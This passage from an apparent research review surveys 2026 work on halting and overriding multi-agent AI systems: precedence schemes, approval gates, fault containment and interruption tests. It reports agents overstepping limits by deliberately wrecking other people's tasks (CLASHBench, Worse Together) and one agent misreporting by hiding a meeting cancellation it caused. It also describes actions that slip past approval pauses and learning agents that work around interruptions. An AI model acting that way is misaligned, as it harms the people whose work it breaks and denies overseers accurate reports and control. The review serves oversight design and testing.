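The evidence for MPAC is thin. In a single run, three agents using MPAC reviewed connected pieces of code in 27 seconds, compared with 132 seconds when they worked one after another and a person mediated. Part of that gain came from working in parallel. A separate demonstration escalated a dispute to an arbiter, but the arbiter was another AI agent, so the demonstration doesn't show how quickly or how well a person would rule.

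MPAC might also miss the conflict between the two sites. The first agent would declare that it was rerouting traffic, and the second that it was shutting down servers. The coordinating program only looks for resources that both agents have listed. Because these scopes do not overlap, it would send no report and freeze nothing. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that MPAC cannot yet detect less direct connections. One remedy would be to make agents declare what their plans depend on as well as what they will change.

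### Structured Authority Injection: ranking human orders

*Structured Authority Injection* (Tran, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses what happens to an order after a person gives it. In the paper, one AI model repeatedly plans the work of a team of robots. The model receives an order in ordinary language as one more message in a long conversation, and may misread it or give it less weight as messages accumulate.

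In one design, a supervisor enters each order in a form with fixed fields. Software rejects incomplete forms and puts the valid orders at the top of every later prompt to the model. The model can read the orders but cannot add, change or delete them.

A supervisor can give three types of order. A constraint adds a limit that is missing from the model, for example that robot 2's battery is nearly flat and it must get no more jobs. A priority makes a task more urgent. A strategy sets a general approach, such as keeping the robots in separate areas, and can expire after a set number of planning cycles. Constraints outrank priorities, and priorities outrank strategies, so if the supervisor makes a job urgent and robot 2 is nearest, another robot should still go. Within one type, a newer order replaces an older one about the same robot or task.

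This is fixed precedence, but only on paper, so to speak. The software ranks the orders, and the model still has to follow them.

Tran and colleagues tested nine models in eight simulated scenarios, with five runs for each combination. Averaging their success rates over the models gives these results:

| Scenario | Type of order | Without the order | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An urgent task is far away | Priority | 92% | 94% |
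| Robots must spread over two zones | Strategy | 89% | 94% |
| Both of these at once | Priority and strategy | 91% | 100% |
| A new task appears partway through | Priority | 83% | 78% |
| One task is in a sealed room | Constraint | 42% | 72% |
| Robots have different abilities | Constraint | 92% | 92% |
| Robots share a narrow corridor | Strategy | 79% | 66% |
| Some cargo needs three robots | Strategy | 78% | 78% |

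The corridor averages leave out one model, which ran out of space for its answer. In the 71 remaining comparisons, the order helped in 18, hurt in 13 and made no difference in 40. The clearest gain was in the sealed room, where the order supplied a fact the model needed. The task that appears partway through is closest to a real override. On that task, six models improved, while one fell from 80% to zero and another from 80% to 17%. Tran and colleagues suspect that extra orders can interfere with planning that was already sound.

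The models in the comparison group received no order, so the experiment shows the effect of giving an order but not the effect of using a form instead of ordinary language. It therefore does not test the design's main claim. The supervisor's orders also came before the first planning cycle, so none of them contradicted a plan already under way. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, were old by October 2026, and newer ones may cope better.

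A designer using the scheme would have to decide when a constraint ends. The paper first describes a constraint as lasting until the supervisor lifts it, but its algorithm also deletes the constraint when the related job is complete, which matters if a robot's battery is still flat at that point.

### SARC: settling conflicts in advance

*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) puts the rules into the software that carries out an agent's actions, so they apply even if the agent ignores them. An organisation declares each rule beforehand, along with its source, when the software checks it and what happens if an action breaks it. A hard rule blocks the action. A soft rule triggers a response afterwards, such as slowing spending. An escalation rule holds the action until a person decides, and the software refuses the action if nobody answers in time.

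When agents' rules conflict, the rule that the organisation has declared takes precedence applies, and if it has not declared one, a person decides. Agents may not negotiate a settlement, because nobody could later check the outcome against a rule. In escalations, legal rules come before contractual ones, and contractual rules before operational ones. When several people have a say over an action, all of them must approve it unless the organisation has declared that one is enough. An agent that passes work to another cannot pass on more authority than it has.

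A hard rule could have protected the two sites. Suppose the company had declared that site 1's capacity must never fall below the traffic it receives. After the engineer's halt, the second agent could shut down servers until site 1 could handle only 200 requests a second, and the software would then block further shutdowns. The company would serve all 800 requests if site 2 was sound and 700 if it was faulty. The rule would work even if the second agent were not informed of the halt, but somebody has to think of the rule beforehand.

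Refusing an action when nobody answers is a less reliable safeguard. It works for a purchase, which can usually wait. But if the software refused to move more users while the other agent kept shutting down their site, it would repeat the engineer's mistake.

Besanson tested SARC in 50 simulations of a purchasing agent, each with 1,000 orders. When the company checked orders only afterwards, the agent placed an average of 27 large orders without approval and used new suppliers 132 times without review. SARC prevented both, but so did a simpler program that checked rules before each action. SARC did much better on a rolling spending limit, with 99 breaches instead of 937. Besanson attributes this to an automatic slowdown, which the simpler program could have had too. SARC also sent about 160 cases to people in each simulation, which would take 16 hours to review at Besanson's assumed six minutes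 per case. The simulations included only one agent, so they did not test the rule against negotiation.

### What happens to everyone else

| | MPAC | Structured Authority Injection | SARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears of an override | The whole group, once it appears as a ruling or a changed declaration | The model that plans for all the robots | The agent that asked for a decision, and its supervising agent through the records |
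| What unaffected agents do | Carry on outside the frozen scope | Carry on with whatever the model assigns | Carry on until a rule stops them |
| What happens when two people disagree | The owners or a named arbiter decide; the scope freezes if they take too long | Nothing specified, as the design assumes one supervisor | A declared rule decides, or the question goes to a person |

MPAC informs the most parties, but the others don't learn of a private order from Alice to her agent until the agent changes its declaration. If the agent withdraws the declaration, MPAC cancels that agent's pending changes, but the paper describes no step that would make Bob's agent reconsider work that relied on those changes. Tran and colleagues mostly avoid this problem by having a single model plan for every robot, which is possible only when one organisation runs them all.

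Their ranking of constraints above strategies would be awkward with two supervisors. If one entered a strategy and the other a constraint, the constraint would take precedence regardless of who was more senior, so each supervisor would soon learn to label everything they entered as a constraint.

SARC's requirement that everyone approve makes sense for starting something risky. If stopping also required everyone's approval, any one person could keep the agents running by withholding it, so the rule suits restarting a group of agents better than halting one.

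### Making a halt take effect

Precedence rules assume that a halt command will stop the agents. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, explains that a group of agents has no single off switch. If someone stops the AI model, the instructions it has already issued may still go through. If someone cuts off one of its tools, the surrounding program may retry or find another route.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found a more basic fault in ordinary agent software. It tested six widely used frameworks, the programs that developers build agents with. Five of them can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five the pause held back only that action. Suppose an agent tries to delete a customer's account, which needs approval, and in the same step emails the customer to confirm the deletion. The software holds the deletion but sends the email, so if the person then refuses, the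 customer has already received a false confirmation.

Khan ran live AI models on unmodified frameworks and found this kind of leak in 215 of 1,200 runs. It happened every time a model issued such a pair of actions together. Models rarely did so in more natural customer-service tasks, where they tended to make changes one at a time, so the fault may go unnoticed for a long time. Khan's remedy is to route all outside actions through a separate gate. The gate blocked all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond per action, but it cannot stop actions that bypass it.

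Stopping everything has a cost as well. Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, tried to stop only the agents that a fault had reached. In their test of a smart home, a planning agent gave a household assistant a schedule with a corrupted entry. Once the assistant had read it, its answers and its commands to a lamp were unreliable. Another agent ran two other devices and never used the schedule. These are the average results when the alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant had started work:

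| What the system stopped | Faulty lamp commands after the alarm | Commands from the healthy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13 | 10 |
| The faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| All commands to devices | 0 | 0 |
| The faulty agent's whole team | 0 | 10 |
| Everything that had used the schedule (Airlock) | 0 | 10 |

Withdrawing the schedule didn't help because the assistant had already read it. Airlock records which agent has read what, traces the fault forward through that record, and freezes only the work the trace reaches. In this case it did no better than stopping the whole team, and the assistant gave no correct answers with either method. Zhan and colleagues report that, across their wider tests, Airlock preserved 68 to 96 percentage points more healthy work than other methods that let no faulty action through.

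A similar record could help carry out a human halt, but it tracks the flow of information, and plans can depend on each other even when no information passes between them. If the agent shutting down site 1 followed a timetable and never read the first agent's reports, the record would show no link between the two agents, and Airlock would leave the site 1 agent running.

### How agents treat each other's work

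Two experiments from autumn 2026 suggest that agents often don't look after each other's work without being told to. A rule might matter less if they did.

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compares groups in which each person has an agent with groups in which a single coordinator serves everyone. In one set of 25 scenarios, between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them has a specific wish. For instance, a man with coeliac disease wants only two side dishes so that the others can spend more of the budget. A run succeeds if the final order or booking respects the wish.

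The researchers then gave the separate agents written house rules. Under the rules for food orders, an agent was not allowed to change another person's items without the consent of that person's agent, or to place the order until everyone had something in it.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | 44% | 37% |
| Separate agents with house rules | 58% | 61% |
| One coordinator | 88% | 75% |

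The house rules helped, but agents kept breaking them. Opus 5 agents made at least one change against the person's wish in 73% of runs, about the same as before. For Sonnet 5, the share fell from 74% to 58%. With both models, agents made more than 90% of their changes to someone else's items before any message from that person's agent.

Some failures occurred because the agent placed the order before seeing the wish. Across four models without house rules, the ordering agent had nearly always been sent the wish, but had seen it by the time it ordered in only 47–67% of cases. The researchers blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, then reran scenarios that had failed. Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they were rerun without the block. Sonnet 5 succeeded in 62%, compared with 30%. Letting only one agent place the order made almost no difference, so the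 coordinator's advantage probably comes from seeing every request rather than from being the only agent able to act.

Written rules worked better elsewhere in the study. In a task where four agents had to get software fixes approved before a deadline, separate agents achieved about 80% of the best possible result and a coordinator just over 90%. When the researchers gave the agents an order of precedence for the fixes, and a lead agent dropped the last one, they reached 97%, though each scenario was run only five times. With instructions, separate agents also outperformed the coordinator in a task about booking urgent patients. Agents may follow a rule about what to do next more readily than one about what to leave alone, but the tasks differ in too many ways to be sure.

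These runs show how well a group carries out a wish that one member knew from the start and nobody changed partway through. That should be easier than carrying out a late override.

*CLASHBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents tasks they could finish by wrecking somebody else's. In each of 268 cases, a program or a booking already holds something the agent needs, such as disk space, a file lock or a meeting room. One agent had to book a room for eight people, found that a regular team meeting had the only suitable one, and cancelled the meeting. It then reported the booking without mentioning the cancellation.

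Across 17 models, agents completed their own task and broke the existing one in 44.5% of runs. The rate ranged from 25% for the best combination of model and software to 61% for the worst. Agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7% of runs and deliberately interfered anyway in 68.5% of those, so ignorance was not the main reason. When they had not recognised the conflict, they interfered in 36.1% of runs. An agent usually has to find the other task before it can act against it, so this difference doesn't mean that noticing a conflict makes agents behave worse.

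When Xie and colleagues also added an instruction to avoid affecting existing work, the share of runs in which the agent broke the other task fell by about six percentage points, to 38.2%. In these stress tests, the agents could stop other people's programs without anyone's approval, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. But they are a good reason not to rely on an agent's restraint. If a person freezes a shared file, the software that controls the file has to block the changes.

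### Agents that learn from being interrupted

Earlier research on interrupting groups of agents addressed a different problem, which arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. If people often interrupt such an agent, it may learn to work around the interruptions. In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong proposed safe interruptibility, in which an agent learns as though the interruptions were not part of its world.

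El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that human interruptions can change what a group of agents learns even if each agent is built to learn nothing from its own interruptions. Suppose two self-driving vans travel one behind the other, and a person often brakes the first. Even if the first van learns nothing from the braking, the second learns to hang back because the van ahead keeps slowing down. The first van then adapts to being followed at a distance, so the braking indirectly changes what it learns too.

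The original definition also relied on the agent eventually learning the best possible behaviour, which is a poor standard when the other agents' behaviour keeps changing. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore required that interruptions not affect how an agent updates what it has learned.

Most later work addresses other questions, largely because the agents have changed. A coding agent built on a language model generally does not retrain itself each time someone stops it. The pressing problem now is finding everything that has to stop. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes tracking every task that agents delegate, so that an authorised person can interrupt the whole computation, and providing a safe way to resume if the alarm was false. The older problem could return, however. Agents often share notes and memories, and if developers train new models on records of interrupted work, those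 models could learn from the interruptions.

### Checks for judging a design

The best way to judge a design is to interrupt the system on purpose before anyone depends on it. Several of the checks below follow recommendations in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), prepared for the Australian government. Others come from Khan's conditions for a proper stop and from the two-site example.

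| What to try | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Halt each agent by itself, at every stage of the plan | The others stop or adjust, and the system stays in a safe state |
| Pause one action for approval while others are running | No action covered by the pause takes effect until the person decides |
| Stop an agent that has started other agents | Those agents stop too, or expire soon afterwards |
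| Withdraw an agent's permission in the middle of a task | The work stops then, not when the next task begins |
| Have two authorised people give opposite orders | A declared rule settles it, and the records show whose order prevailed |
| Leave a request for a decision unanswered | The system does something that is safe for the whole group |
| Resume after a false alarm | No agent repeats an action it had already completed |

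Testers should check whether agents stop when ordered to halt, and also count what they do after the order. *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) describes a simple test. An agent starts a routine check of a server and, after its first or second command, receives an order to halt. The experimenters count any further commands and record whether the agent's final message mentions the halt. For a group, the count should also include commands from every agent that was relying on the one that stopped.

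Human reviewers need testing too. Reid and colleagues suggest inserting known errors into the requests for approval and measuring how many the reviewers catch at their normal workload. They also want reviewers to have the authority to stop an agent, withdraw its tools or undo its work. A reviewer who could only approve or reject the next request could not have restarted site 1.

A company can run all of these checks on its own agents. If one of the agents belongs to another company, each company can test only its own side, and they will need an agreement that lets a halt on one side take effect on the other. The two companies should also rehearse that halt together, since each could pass every check alone and still leave the other's agent running.
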